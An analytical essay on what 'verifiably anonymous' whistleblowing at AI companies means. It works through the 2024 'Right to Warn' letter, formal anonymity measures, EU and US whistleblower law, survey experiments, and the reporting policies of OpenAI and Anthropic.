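# What "verifiably anonymous" reporting means: confidentiality, anonymity, unlinkability and who can check

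## What the 2024 letter asked for and the terms needed to read it

"Verifiably anonymous" is a phrase from *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of 4 June 2024 in which thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies asked for a safe way to raise concerns about the technology's risks. Employers in many industries already run reporting lines that promise anonymity, but the signatories wanted a process that was *verifiably* anonymous. They did not define "verifiably".

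Seven of the thirteen signatories gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had worked at OpenAI. Ramana Kumar had worked at Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked there. The other six signed as "Anonymous", four as current OpenAI employees and two as former ones. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

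The letter grew out of a dispute over exit agreements. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign contracts indefinitely barring them from criticising the company, or lose equity they had already earned (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). Kokotajlo had refused to sign, risking equity that news outlets valued at roughly $1.7 to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms, but the letter's signatories had a wider complaint. Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. Their confidentiality agreements also prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault.

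They asked AI companies to commit to four principles, which in brief are:

1. no agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and no retaliation through a person's vested pay or equity;
2. an anonymous process for raising such concerns;
3. a culture of open criticism, within the limits of trade secrets;
4. no retaliation against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

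The second principle asks each company for a "verifiably anonymous process" that both its present staff and people who have left can use to report worries about risk. Their reports should reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent body that understands the subject.

The second principle matters all the more because of a concession in the fourth. The signatories accepted that once "an adequate process for anonymously raising concerns" to those recipients exists, employees should try it before going public. Until then, employees should remain free to go public. So a company that can claim to have such a process can also claim that its employees should use it first. OpenAI's spokeswoman responded to the letter partly by pointing to the company's Integrity Line, a hotline for anonymous concerns that, AIWI reports, had been open since April 2024. Whether that hotline was what the signatories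 wanted depends on what "verifiably" means.

Hardly anyone seems to have asked at the time what "verifiably anonymous" meant. The debate was about leaks. Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected that colleagues would stop confiding in safety staff who might go public, and TIME reported his criticism alongside the signatories' case. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, thought that the fourth principle went too far but that the first three "should be entirely uncontroversial". He summarized the second as "an anonymous mechanism", leaving out "verifiably", and AIWI left it out too. TechRepublic wrote "an anonymous, approved path", while VentureBeat wrote "a verifiable anonymous process", which means something slightly different. TIME mentioned a process for raising concerns but neither anonymity nor verification.

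### How Saunders explained it

Of the signatories, Saunders explains the letter most fully, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. His general aim was for concerns to be heard without anyone having to trust the company to handle them by itself, since "trust is a poor way to relate to any corporation". He called the principles a direction for law and company policy and expected any real implementation to need more detail, but he thought employees and the public should be able to tell whether a company was broadly following them.

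He bases the second principle on corporate leaders' incentive to minimise or silence problems that would hurt the company's reputation. Employees therefore need anonymity to protect them from retaliation, and their concerns should reach people outside the company at the same time as people inside it, so that someone without a conflict of interest can evaluate them. Where no competent regulator exists, he thinks an independent organisation should fill that role. It would have a duty to keep the company's secrets and enough standing to say publicly that it had received worrying reports, even if it could not share the details.

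He illustrated this with an imaginary company, AICorp. In his good example, employees can report anonymously and simultaneously to every board member, an employee at a relevant regulator such as the US Federal Trade Commission, and a technically trained person at a government body that has expertise but no regulatory power. In his bad example, AICorp's whistleblower phone line goes to a single board member, who can tell who is calling and can keep an embarrassing concern quiet.

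The phone line fails on two counts, and it would still fail on one of them if the director were perfectly discreet. Saunders objected to the director's *ability* to tell who the employee is, whatever the director then does with the knowledge. In the good example, AICorp "allows concerns to be anonymously and simultaneously reported", but the example doesn't explain how an employee could check that the anonymity is real, and the system would look the same to her if AICorp secretly logged every sender.

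Saunders returned to the subject in September 2024, before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, he asked Congress to make it "safe and easy" for insiders to communicate, by which he meant a clear point of contact and legal protections (Saunders, 2024). He attached the letter as an appendix. The safety he asked for comes from the law, which protects a reporter after someone has identified her, whereas anonymity is supposed to prevent anyone from identifying her.

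### Two readings of "verifiably"

Neither the letter nor Saunders's commentary contains a definition of the word, and it will bear two meanings.

"Verifiably anonymous" may mean that someone can check the *anonymity*. Before an employee relies on the company's claim that nobody can work out who sent a report, she or somebody acting for her can find out whether it is true. The grammar supports this reading, since an adverb in front of an adjective normally qualifies the adjective. The remark about trust also supports it, because an employee who has to take the company's word for her anonymity is trusting the company when she has most to lose. Saunders's wish that employees and the public should be able to tell covered all four principles, but applied to this one it comes close to a demand for checkable anonymity.

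The phrase may instead mean that the recipient can check the *reporter*, confirming that she works or worked at the company without learning who she is. A regulator who gets an unsigned message about a dangerous model has reason to want this, because the message could have come from an engineer, a competitor or a prankster. The letter itself raises the same problem, since readers can't confirm from the page alone that the four people listed as "Anonymous, currently OpenAI" work at OpenAI.

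*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers a similar difficulty in the setting of treaties, where an inspecting party wants to hear from employees of the party under inspection. The suggested ways of confirming that they are genuine include looking at their publications and social media, and testing whether they know what someone in their role should know. Another is to compare the number of people who claim a role with the number one would expect. Looking up someone's publications requires her name, or something close to it. These methods prove that a person is an insider by finding out more about her, which is fine for an inspector who may know who she is and useless for a reporter who wants no one to know. (Cryptographers have ways to prove employment and nothing else.)

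A process can have either property without the other. Suppose an employee types a letter, leaves off the return address and posts it from a distant town. She can judge for herself how well this hides her, but the recipient has no proof that she is an insider. If she uses a web form behind the company's staff login, the recipient knows that an employee wrote the report, but the company may be able to look up which one.

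The signatories probably meant anonymity that can be checked, though the only evidence is word order and a few sentences from one of them. Boards and regulators will want proof of employment in any case, and a process that supplies it must keep the reporter anonymous.

### The vocabulary

A claim of anonymity can be checked only if it is definite enough to be true or false. Computer scientists have worked on how to make such claims precise since the 1980s. A common reference is *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010), which went through about thirty versions in ten years. Its basic setting has senders, recipients, a network that carries messages between them, and someone trying to work out who sent what.

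Pfitzmann and Hansen call this party the attacker and note that other authors prefer *adversary*. Neither word implies wrongdoing, and the adversary may be acting entirely legally. For a report about an AI company, the adversary is whoever the reporter needs protection from, together with everything that party can see. It might be a manager with a staff list or an administrator with the network logs. Pfitzmann and Hansen allow for adversaries inside the system as well as outside it and assume that an adversary forgets nothing.

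*Anonymity* means that the adversary "cannot sufficiently identify the subject within a set of subjects". That set, called the *anonymity set*, is everyone who could have sent the message, given what the adversary knows. The cryptographer David Chaum introduced the idea of an anonymity set in 1988. The definition includes "sufficiently" because anonymity comes in degrees, and different uses may need different thresholds. If the set has only one member, the sender has no anonymity. Because the adversary forgets nothing, the set for a given message can shrink but never grow. If an AI company doubles its staff the month after a report arrives, the new employees don't enlarge the reporter's anonymity set.

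A *pseudonym* is an identifier other than a person's real name, such as the case number that a hotline issues. Some such label is hard to avoid because, as Pfitzmann and Hansen point out, perfect anonymity and unlinkability would prevent useful two-way communication. Saunders, for example, imagined a company that must respond to each concern within 30 days, which it can only do if it has somewhere to send the response. How well a pseudonym hides a reporter depends on who can connect it to her. One of Pfitzmann and Hansen's examples is a bank account number, whose holder the bank can always look up.

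*Confidentiality* means that someone in the process knows who reported and has a duty not to tell others. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) models this precisely with an operation called Seal. When a protected report comes in, the institution replaces the reporter's name in the record with a pseudonym and stores the link between the two in a vault. Only designated investigators may open the vault, and the institution logs every access. The reporter may be anonymous to a colleague who sees the sealed record, but she is not anonymous to an investigator with access to the vault, where her protection consists of rules and logs. Seal changes only the name, so any details about dates, places and events stay in the record.

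*Unlinkability* means that the adversary cannot sufficiently tell whether two items, such as two messages or a message and a person, are related. If all senders are equally likely, two messages are unlinkable when the probability the adversary assigns to their sharing a sender stays close to one divided by the number of senders. Anonymity is a special case in which a person and the message she sent are unlinkable. Two unsigned reports can still be linkable to each other, which is a separate danger.

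All of these definitions have meaning only relative to an adversary. Pfitzmann and Hansen write in a footnote, "Anonymity is relative with respect to the attacker". Suppose an employee of an AI company submits a report. For a newspaper reader who knows only that an employee wrote it, the anonymity set is the whole staff. For the author's manager, who knows which people worked on the project, the set is much smaller. If the author uploaded the report from her work laptop, an administrator who can read the logs can narrow it to her alone. So nobody can check a company's claim that its channel is "anonymous" unless the company says against whom.

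### A worked example

Suppose the management of an AI company with 400 staff receives an unsigned report about the results of a safety evaluation and what happened in the week after they came in. At first, any of the 400 might have written it. But only 8 people knew of the evaluation, and 2 of them were on leave that week, so the anonymity set shrinks to 6.

The channel may have worked flawlessly. Management narrowed the possible senders from 400 to 6 by reading the report and looking at the calendar. Much of the technical literature deliberately leaves this step out. For example, Pfitzmann and Hansen assume in their main definitions that the adversary learns nothing about the sender from the content of the message. That assumption is reasonable for designing networks but wrong for whistleblowing, where a report is only useful if it contains something that few people know.

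*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that in at least 90% of its cases the whistleblower was an employee of the organisation at fault. It suggests that insiders may be the only people able to know about many kinds of wrongdoing. At least a third of the whistleblowers were executives, who see more than most employees and belong to a smaller group. Only 13% sought anonymity, but this is weak evidence because the sample consists of famous cases, and anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous.

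Counting six possible reporters as equally anonymous assumes that management suspects them all equally. Suppose one of them had already objected to the evaluation in a meeting, as an employee who turns to an anonymous process may well have tried the ordinary ones first. Management now gives her a probability of 0.5 of being the reporter and each of the other five 0.1. The set still has six members, so its size doesn't reflect this change.

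Serjantov and Danezis, in *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity*, proposed a measure that captures the change. They took the entropy of the adversary's probabilities, a quantity from information theory:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that person $i$ sent the message. The result is in bits, and gives the amount of further information that the adversary needs, on average, to settle on one person. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that cuts the field in half. For $N$ equally likely people the formula reduces to $\log_2 N$, so six equal suspects give 2.58 bits. With the earlier objector at 0.5, the sum is

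$$0.5 \times 1 + 5 \times 0.1 \times 3.32 = 2.16 \text{ bits.}$$

Raising 2 to that power gives about 4.5, so by this measure management is as uncertain as if it had four or five equally likely suspects.

| What management knows | Probability of the likeliest person | Entropy (bits) | Effective set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member of staff wrote the report | 0.0025 | 8.64 | 400 |
| The author knew of the evaluation | 0.125 | 3.00 | 8 |
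| Two of those eight were on leave | 0.167 | 2.58 | 6 |
| One of the six had objected before | 0.5 | 2.16 | 4.5 |

The last row should worry the earlier objector more than the drop from 6 to 4.5 suggests, because her own probability has tripled, from one in six to one in two. Entropy averages over everyone in the set, and *On the Measurement of Privacy as an Attacker's Estimation Error* (2011) cites critics who object that an average may have little relevance to a particular person in the worst position. One alternative they suggest is min-entropy, which depends only on the most likely suspect's probability. Here it is $-\log_2 0.5$, or 1 bit, which corresponds to an effective set of 2.

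Entropy also responds strongly to people whom nobody seriously suspects, an objection that *Technical Privacy Metrics* (2015) records. Suppose management allows a one-in-ten chance that the author was someone outside the six who had heard the story over lunch, and spreads that tenth evenly over the other 394 staff. Entropy rises to 3.28 bits and the effective set more than doubles, to 9.7 people, but the earlier objector's probability falls only from 0.5 to 0.45. Pfitzmann and Hansen make the general point that a system can give its users as a whole any amount of anonymity and do nothing for the "likely suspects". Entropy nevertheless remains a standard measure. *Quantifying Mix Network Privacy Erosion with Generative Models* (2025), a study of networks that shuffle messages to hide their senders, found that entropy also understates how much an adversary learns as messages accumulate.

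The earlier objector also may not have written the report. If one of the other five did, the real author is now harder to identify, because their estimated chance of being the author has fallen from one in six to one in ten, and the objector is wrongly suspected.

### What a channel can promise

No operator of a reporting channel can guarantee an anonymity set of a given size, because the size depends on what the reporter writes and what her employer already knows. An operator can make the narrower promise that using the channel gives the adversary no *additional* information about her. Pfitzmann and Hansen use "anonymity delta" for the difference between a person's anonymity after the adversary's observations and her anonymity given only what the adversary knew beforehand. A delta of zero means that the adversary learned nothing new. Somebody could in principle check a claim of zero delta,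 for instance by examining whether a web form records network addresses. But a delta of zero doesn't protect an employee who was the only person who knew of the evaluation, because she had no anonymity to begin with.

The adversary can also observe events outside the reporting channel. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) considers an employee who reports in confidence to an independent auditor. Soon afterwards, the auditor investigates her employer. The employer never sees the report, but it sees the investigation, and if only a few people had the relevant information, it may be able to infer who probably reported. The adversary in the paper's model is the audited organisation, which has near-complete knowledge of its own affairs. The paper proposes that the auditor add randomness to its choice of whom to audit, so that an audit does not necessarily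 mean somebody has complained.

Richter and Kusner measure the protection by comparing two worlds that differ only in whether one particular report exists. The organisation watches the sequence of audits and guesses which world it is in. They prove that, under a method with privacy parameter $\delta$, the audits can raise its chance of guessing correctly by at most $\delta/2$, whatever it believed beforehand. With $\delta$ at 0.1, an organisation that started at even odds would be right at most 55% of the time. The drawback is that the auditor sometimes investigates a company other than the one with the most reports against it. The guarantee covers only the choice of whom to audit, not what the auditor does after arriving. If the auditor's first question is about the evaluation that eight people knew of, management can use a calendar to work out which of them reported it.

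## The view that a protected identity is enough

An unsigned report gives its author little protection if management can identify her by checking a calendar, and she still bears the drawbacks of anonymity. Many whistleblower laws and company policies instead have the reporter give her name to a few people who must keep it confidential, and the law forbids her employer to retaliate against her. On this view, Saunders's imaginary phone line, where one director can tell who is calling, would lose one of its two faults if the director had an enforced duty to keep callers' identities secret.

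### The case for giving a name

Suppose an employee reports that her managers misdescribed the results of a safety evaluation. The investigator will want to know which version of the results she saw and whether she kept a copy. If he knows who she is, he can ask her right away. Some hotlines let an investigator exchange messages with an anonymous reporter through a case number, but she has to log in again to see his questions, and each answer may shrink her anonymity set.

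A named reporter is also easier to believe. The investigator can confirm that she works at the company and was in a position to know what she claims, and she has something to lose if she is lying. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, requires member states to penalise people who knowingly make false reports, but a court can only penalise someone it can identify.

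False reports matter because they use up attention that honest ones need. In *Whistleblower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) ran a laboratory experiment in which protecting whistleblowers increased reporting of misbehaviour. But unfounded reports made prosecutors less willing to investigate, so the protection deterred less misconduct than it should have. Named reporting has this problem too, since legal protection can attract unfounded reports just as anonymity can.

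An investigator who knows the reporter's name can also protect it better. If he talks to her before he starts, she can warn him that only two people attended the meeting he plans to ask about. If he has only an unsigned report, he may expose its author without noticing.

The legal argument is probably the strongest. To win a retaliation case, an employee has to connect her employer's action to her report, and an employer who never learned who wrote the report has an obvious defence. A manager can try the same defence against a confidential reporter by claiming that nobody told him her name, but she can prove that the report was hers because the company holds a dated record of it. Under the Directive, once she shows that she reported and then suffered a detriment, the court must presume retaliation, and whoever took the action against her must prove that it was justified.

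Anonymous reporters formally have the same right. If someone identifies them later and they suffer retaliation, the Directive protects them on the same conditions as anyone else. But they may lack proof that they wrote the report. A case number and password might prove it if the employee kept them, though keeping them is slightly dangerous for someone who wants to stay anonymous.

### How the Directive protects a name

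The European Union's Directive covers people who learn through their work about breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as product safety and personal data protection. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give the reporter feedback within three months of the acknowledgment. An outside firm hired to run the channel must meet the same standards.

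Article 16 prohibits disclosing a reporter's identity, without her explicit consent, to anyone beyond the authorised staff who receive or follow up reports. The rule also covers any other information from which her identity "may be directly or indirectly deduced". An exception allows disclosure where the law requires it in an investigation or court case, and the reporter is usually warned first. Member states must penalise people who break the rule.

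This rule is much better than one that covers only names, because it also covers information from which identity can be deduced. In the safety evaluation example, it protects the fact that the author was at work in a particular week just as it protects her name.

It is hard to see how an investigator could follow the rule exactly, though. He can't ask the evaluation team what happened without revealing that somebody has complained about the evaluation, and the team knows that only eight people could have made the complaint. If asking counts as disclosing information that could identify her, he needs her consent first, which is another reason to prefer a reporter he can consult. If it doesn't count, the protection is weaker than it looks. The article doesn't explain what counts as disclosure.

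Article 16 also restricts disclosure but does not cover working out who the reporter is. If a manager infers the reporter's name from a calendar, nobody has disclosed it to him, so under the Directive's wording he seems to do nothing wrong until he retaliates.

National laws can widen or narrow the group of people who know a reporter's identity. Irish law, as given in Better Regulation's *Duty of confidentiality*, lets the person who receives a report share the reporter's identity with others whom the recipient "reasonably considers may be necessary" for handling it. An Irish employee who reports to one person therefore relies on that person's judgement about who else needs to know.

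The Directive offers much less to someone who won't give her name. Article 6 lets member states decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports and follow them up, and Article 9 requires diligent follow-up of such reports only where national law provides for it. So a company might have to investigate an anonymous report in one member state but be free to ignore the same report in another. The drafters evidently regarded confidentiality as the standard protection and anonymity as optional.

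### "Confidential, anonymous" in American law

The US Congress used both words in Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate accounting. The section requires every listed company's audit committee, the part of the board that oversees its accounts, to have procedures for the "confidential, anonymous submission" of employees' concerns about questionable accounting or auditing. The SEC, the US securities regulator, explained the reason in its 2003 rule implementing the section. It said that audit committees depend on management for much of their information, that management may not want to report its own questionable practices, and that employees may keep quiet for fear of reprisal.

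A submission can't be both confidential and anonymous to the same recipient. ISO 37002, the international standard for whistleblowing systems, distinguishes confidential whistleblowing, where the recipient knows who the reporter is and shares that identity only with those who need to know, from anonymous whistleblowing, where the recipient gets the information without the identity.

The American phrase could mean that employees may choose either kind of protection, or that the channel must hide the sender and also stop the contents from spreading. It could even describe a hotline where an outside firm knows who called and the employer doesn't. The SEC did not choose between these readings, because it declined to require specific procedures and left each audit committee to design its own. A minority had asked it to be more specific, mainly consultants and firms that sold such services.

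Section 806 of the same Act separately protects whistleblowers, so Congress did not treat anonymity as a substitute for legal protection. The law firm Perkins Coie pointed this protection out to companies setting up their procedures, in *Whistleblower Provisions of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*. An employee with an accounting concern could therefore have both anonymity and legal protection, but Section 301 does not help an employee whose concern is about a dangerous model.

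### A promise about conduct

Confidentiality is a promise about how people will behave. When a company tells an employee "only two investigators will know your name," it is promising that neither of them will reveal it for as long as they remember it. She can find out who they are and ask how they treated people who reported earlier, but she can't find out whether one of them will mention her to the head of research next month, and she may never hear of it if that happens.

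Outsiders can test some kinds of conduct. In *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes reported four cases of alleged misconduct to nearly 250 firms to see whether their hotlines were accessible and how they responded. But a test like this shows only how a firm treats the caller, not what the person who took the call told colleagues afterwards.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (October 2024) was the first whistleblowing policy that a leading AI company made public. In it, OpenAI promised to treat concerns confidentially "to the extent possible", to review them properly. The policy did not specify who would learn a reporter's name or what might make confidentiality impossible. AIWI evaluated the policy and summarised its findings in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). It found seven problems that it thought likely to deter well-informed staff, including the lack of a clear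 account of who could see a whistleblower's identity. OpenAI's revised policy of January 2026 limits that access to people who need to know, and an appendix for EU staff repeats the Directive's rule about deduction.

Employees could also report anonymously through the Integrity Line, and the 2024 policy forbade OpenAI's personnel to seek out the identity of anyone who did. In some cases they probably could have identified the reporter, as could the management of any company that receives a detailed report. Software can't stop a manager from checking a calendar to work out who wrote a report, but a company can forbid it. This supports the confidentiality view, because even an anonymous channel needs promises about conduct when the report itself can reveal who wrote it.

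OpenAI's rule against trying to identify reporters covered only people who used the Integrity Line anonymously. An employee who emailed the legal team in confidence was promised confidentiality only "to the extent possible". The policy provided for discipline for retaliation but named no penalty for trying to unmask someone. The rule also didn't cover a manager who read a report and immediately thought of the woman who objected in last month's meeting, because that manager hadn't tried to find out who wrote it. A reporter would want both OpenAI's restriction on trying to identify them and the Directive's restriction on disclosing their identity.

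The policy also said that people who gave their name and contact details might receive feedback on the results, "as appropriate and on a case-by-case basis", but it offered nothing similar to those who didn't.

The legal protection in the confidentiality view depends heavily on where the employee works and what she reports. According to AIWI, existing American whistleblower statutes may not cover some AI safety concerns, especially outside California. The US Supreme Court has also held that the anti-retaliation provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial law, do not protect people who report only inside their company and not to the SEC. The Directive applies to breaches of EU law, which now include violations of the EU's AI Act, but the signatories of the 2024 letter were worried about risks that no law yet addressed. An employee who reports such a risk gives up her name and may get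 no legal protection in return.

### Does legal protection work better than anonymity?

Wallmeier (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, compared the two in an experiment with 147 students in Hamburg. In each round, a "manager" could embezzle money at a third person's expense. An "employee" decided whether to report her, which would trigger an investigation. The manager and employee then played a game in which she could either invest money in him, hoping he would return a profit, or take some of his money.

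The experiment offered two kinds of protection. With *immunity*, the manager could not take money from an employee who had reported. With *anonymity*, she did not learn whether he had reported until the game was over. Participants played for real money, so the study measured behaviour in a game and not just stated intentions. Employees had to say what they would do if the manager embezzled and if she didn't, which also showed whether they would make false reports.

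| Protection | Employees reporting real embezzlement | Employees reporting falsely | Managers embezzling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 13% | 41% |
| Immunity | 87% | 31% | 24% |
| Anonymity | 84% | 22% | 32% |
| Both | 89% | 54% | 8% |

Immunity raised honest reporting by 15 percentage points, which is unlikely to be chance, while anonymity raised it by 12, which could be chance. These results don't show that legal protection works better. The same people played with and without immunity, but a separate, smaller group played with anonymity, so the experiment was better at detecting an effect of immunity. Immunity also always came in the second half of a session, after participants had had eight rounds of practice.

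Immunity in the laboratory was also far better than anything a court can provide. The rules of the game prevented the manager from taking a reporter's money, and nobody had to hire a lawyer. But because a report guaranteed the employee's money, some people reported innocent managers as insurance. The real-world equivalent would be an employee who expects to lose her job and files a complaint to make herself harder to dismiss.

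Another worry is that an anonymous line draws reports away from better channels. Kaplan and Schultz studied this in *Intentions to Report Questionable Acts*, after Sarbanes-Oxley made such lines compulsory. They found that when an anonymous channel existed, people were less likely to say they would use one that required their name. That is a loss if named reports are more useful. But the study measured what people said they would do about an imaginary fraud, which may differ from what they would do about a real one.

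### Confidential and anonymous surveys

Surveys on embarrassing subjects provide a more direct comparison of confidentiality with anonymity. For *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate* (2014), Murdoch, Simon and colleagues mailed a questionnaire about sexual assault, childhood abuse, combat and mental health to 324 male veterans. The men had served at the time of the 1990–91 Gulf War and had applied for disability benefits for post-traumatic stress. The researchers randomly assigned each man to one of three levels of privacy.

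In the *confidential* group, the questionnaire's front page had a visible code that linked the answers to a name. In the *envelope* group, the code was on the return envelope, which staff separated from the questionnaire as soon as they opened it. In the *postcard* group, neither the questionnaire nor its envelope had an individual code. The veteran posted a coded card separately to show that he had replied.

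| Condition | Returned the survey | Respondents disclosing sexual abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | 56.0% | 14.8% |
| Envelope | 63.3% | 33.3% |
| Postcard | 62.3% | 13.6% |

The last column shows that the middle group disclosed more than twice as much sexual abuse as either of the others, and the most private group disclosed slightly less than the least private, so more privacy did not simply produce more candour. Childhood physical abuse showed a different pattern, with the highest figure in the postcard group (75.8%, against 57.4% in the confidential group), though that difference was not quite statistically significant. The differences in response rate between the groups were well within the range of chance. Money had a clearer effect on response, since 68.1% of the men offered $20 replied, compared with 52.8% of those offered $10.

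Only about 9, 23 and 9 men disclosed sexual abuse in the three groups, and the researchers designed the trial to detect the effect of money on response rates. They suspect that each condition attracted different kinds of people, in which case the percentages are poor evidence about honesty. The veterans had some reason to care who saw their answers, because the letters came from the department that decided their benefits. However, none of them was accusing an employer of wrongdoing. The trial gives decent reason to doubt that anonymity always brings out more information, but it is weak evidence about whistleblowers.

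### Whether anyone varied the checking

For "verifiably anonymous" reporting, the interesting question is whether people behave differently when they can check the promise. The veterans' trial comes close to testing this. Murdoch and colleagues note that participants in the envelope condition had to rely on the researchers' integrity, while the postcard method was supposed to make this unnecessary. But the two groups also differed in how much privacy they actually had and in how much work they had to do, since one group had an extra card to post.

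Veterans in the postcard group could also check less than it appeared. Every questionnaire had a sticker on the back that looked like a return address and contained a short code for facts such as the veteran's age group, branch of service and benefit status. This let the researchers compare people who replied with people who didn't. Each code was broad enough that it could apply to hundreds of thousands of veterans, but the researchers had posted only 324 questionnaires, and at first they held a file that matched names to codes. For anyone with that file, the anonymity set was the handful or dozens of men on the mailing list who shared a code. The researchers deleted each man's entry when his reply came in, so the "completely anonymous" condition depended on their conduct.

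Other experiments varied how privacy assurances looked or how participants felt about them. Van der Haer and Meidert (2014), in *Undisclosed privacy. The effect of privacy rights design on response rates*, changed how prominently a web survey displayed its privacy assurances, for instance by putting them in bold. *Are You Willing to Self-Disclose for Science?* used images and instructions to make students feel more trusting about privacy. Neither study gave participants a way to check whether the assurances were true.

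A survey method called randomized response does let respondents see their own protection. Suppose a woman rolls a die where nobody else can see it. If she rolls a 1 she must answer "yes", if she rolls a 6 she must answer "no", and otherwise she tells the truth. Nobody can tell whether her "yes" is a confession or an instruction from the die, but the researchers can still estimate the true share $\pi$ of people who did the thing in question. If a fraction $\lambda$ of all respondents answer "yes", then

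$$\lambda = \frac{1}{6} + \frac{2}{3}\pi.$$

If 30% say "yes", for example, an estimated 20% did it. The respondent doesn't have to trust anyone to keep her answer secret, because only she knows what she rolled.

People don't seem to find this very reassuring. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018), in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, report nine experiments. In several, the method produced lower estimates of sensitive behaviour than direct questions did. Respondents worried that an innocent answer would look like an admission. A woman with nothing to confess may not want to say "yes" when she rolls a 1, even if the mathematics protects her. De Schrijver (2012), in *Sample survey on sensitive topics*, tested two online versions and found that respondents understood one better than the other but trusted neither very much.

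So people may remain unpersuaded by a protection they can check. A reporting channel might do better than a die, since its users have more at stake and more reason to study how it works. These experiments can't settle this, because none gave two groups the same protection and let only one verify it. For now, the case for making anonymity verifiable has to rest on what an employee would be right to believe, rather than on evidence that she would report more often.

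### What AI staff expect

There is a little evidence about AI companies. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page urging companies to publish their policies, draws on interviews with current and former insiders and on an anonymous survey. It concludes that a large share of insiders are unaware of their company's internal whistleblowing system or don't understand it, and that some suspect reporting would be useless or even a trap. AIWI gives no sample size or response rate with these claims, and people who are unhappy with their employer may be more willing to talk to a whistleblower organisation. The claims are best taken as evidence that such worries exist, not as a measure of how common they are.

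One respondent found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. That discomfort may have been justified, since a former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when someone took the internal whistleblowing training. Another respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

That second fear is a problem for the view that a protected identity is enough. The Directive prohibits ostracism and unfair performance reviews as well as dismissal, but an employee who stops getting invitations to meetings has little evidence to show a court. Her best protection is that her manager doesn't know she reported, and in a confidential process this depends on everyone who knows keeping quiet.

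## The view that an outside hotline makes a report anonymous

To stop managers from revealing a reporter's name, an employer can pay an outside company, a *hotline vendor*, to receive reports and pass on only the text. This would remove the fault in Saunders's imaginary phone line that worried him most directly, because the director would no longer hear the caller.

OpenAI and Anthropic both use outside hotline vendors, and both say they cannot find out who sent an anonymous report. This is a stronger claim than a promise of discretion, because it should hold even if a manager wants to know. Whether it is true depends mostly on what data the vendor collects and what it would do with that data.

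### The case for a hotline

NAVEX, an American company, runs a widely used hotline called EthicsPoint. NAVEX's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for a customer's staff, describes how it works. An employee fills in a web form or calls a free number, where an interviewer types her answers into the same form. She can leave the section for her name blank. The report goes to NAVEX's server, and NAVEX makes it available only to the people at her company who handle that type of complaint. Anyone she accuses gets no notice of the report and can't open it.

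She also receives a user name and chooses a password so she can return to answer the company's questions. NAVEX calls this an "anonymous dialogue". It partly answers the objection that investigators can do little with an unsigned report.

On this view, the vendor is a good choice to trust with a reporter's identity because it has little use for it. It doesn't work with the reporter, doesn't decide her pay and has no stake in whether the safety evaluation went badly. A manager who wanted to unmask her would have to persuade another company to help, which would leave evidence at both companies. A vendor caught helping would also risk its business with every other employer, and EQS, a Munich company whose hotline competes with NAVEX's, claims more than 14,000 customers. If an employer runs its own web form, an administrator can look up the sender in an afternoon without anyone else finding out.

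These are decent arguments, but they concern the vendor's incentives, and the vendor also has an incentive to protect the employer, which pays for the hotline. In *Whistleblowing Software for Secure Reporting and Case Management*, a sales page last reviewed in May 2026, EQS says under the heading "The audit trail is the product" that it built the software to defend the programme that processed the reports. A vendor can want that and also want reporters to be safe, but if the two ever conflict, it has a financial reason to side with the employer.

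### What Anthropic and OpenAI claim

In December 2025 Anthropic published its *RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy*. The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, contains Anthropic's rules for managing the risks of its more powerful models. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) points out that the reporting policy covers only suspected breaches of those rules, and that Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies that were not public at the time.

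Anthropic named NAVEX EthicsPoint as the tool for anonymous reports and wrote that it "cannot unmask the identity of any reporter". In a February 2026 version, Anthropic blanked out the vendor's name and called the option "fully anonymous".

The December wording, "cannot unmask", is better than "fully anonymous", which sounds stronger but specifies no adversary. "Cannot unmask" identifies the adversary (Anthropic) and what it is supposed to be unable to do, so a reader can see what would make the claim false. If Anthropic meant it literally, the claim is too broad, because any company can unmask a reporter whose report describes a meeting that she attended alone.

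Removing the vendor's name also makes Anthropic's promise harder for the public to check. When the policy named NAVEX, anyone could compare NAVEX's terms with that promise. Now outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic still uses NAVEX. There may be a good reason for removing the name, such as making it harder to set up a fake hotline, and employees presumably learn who the vendor is when they open the form.

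In 2024, OpenAI had a rule that forbade staff to seek out the identity of anyone who used its Integrity Line anonymously. In its January 2026 policy, OpenAI claims to be unable to identify these users: "we have no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". The policy's main text no longer contains the rule.

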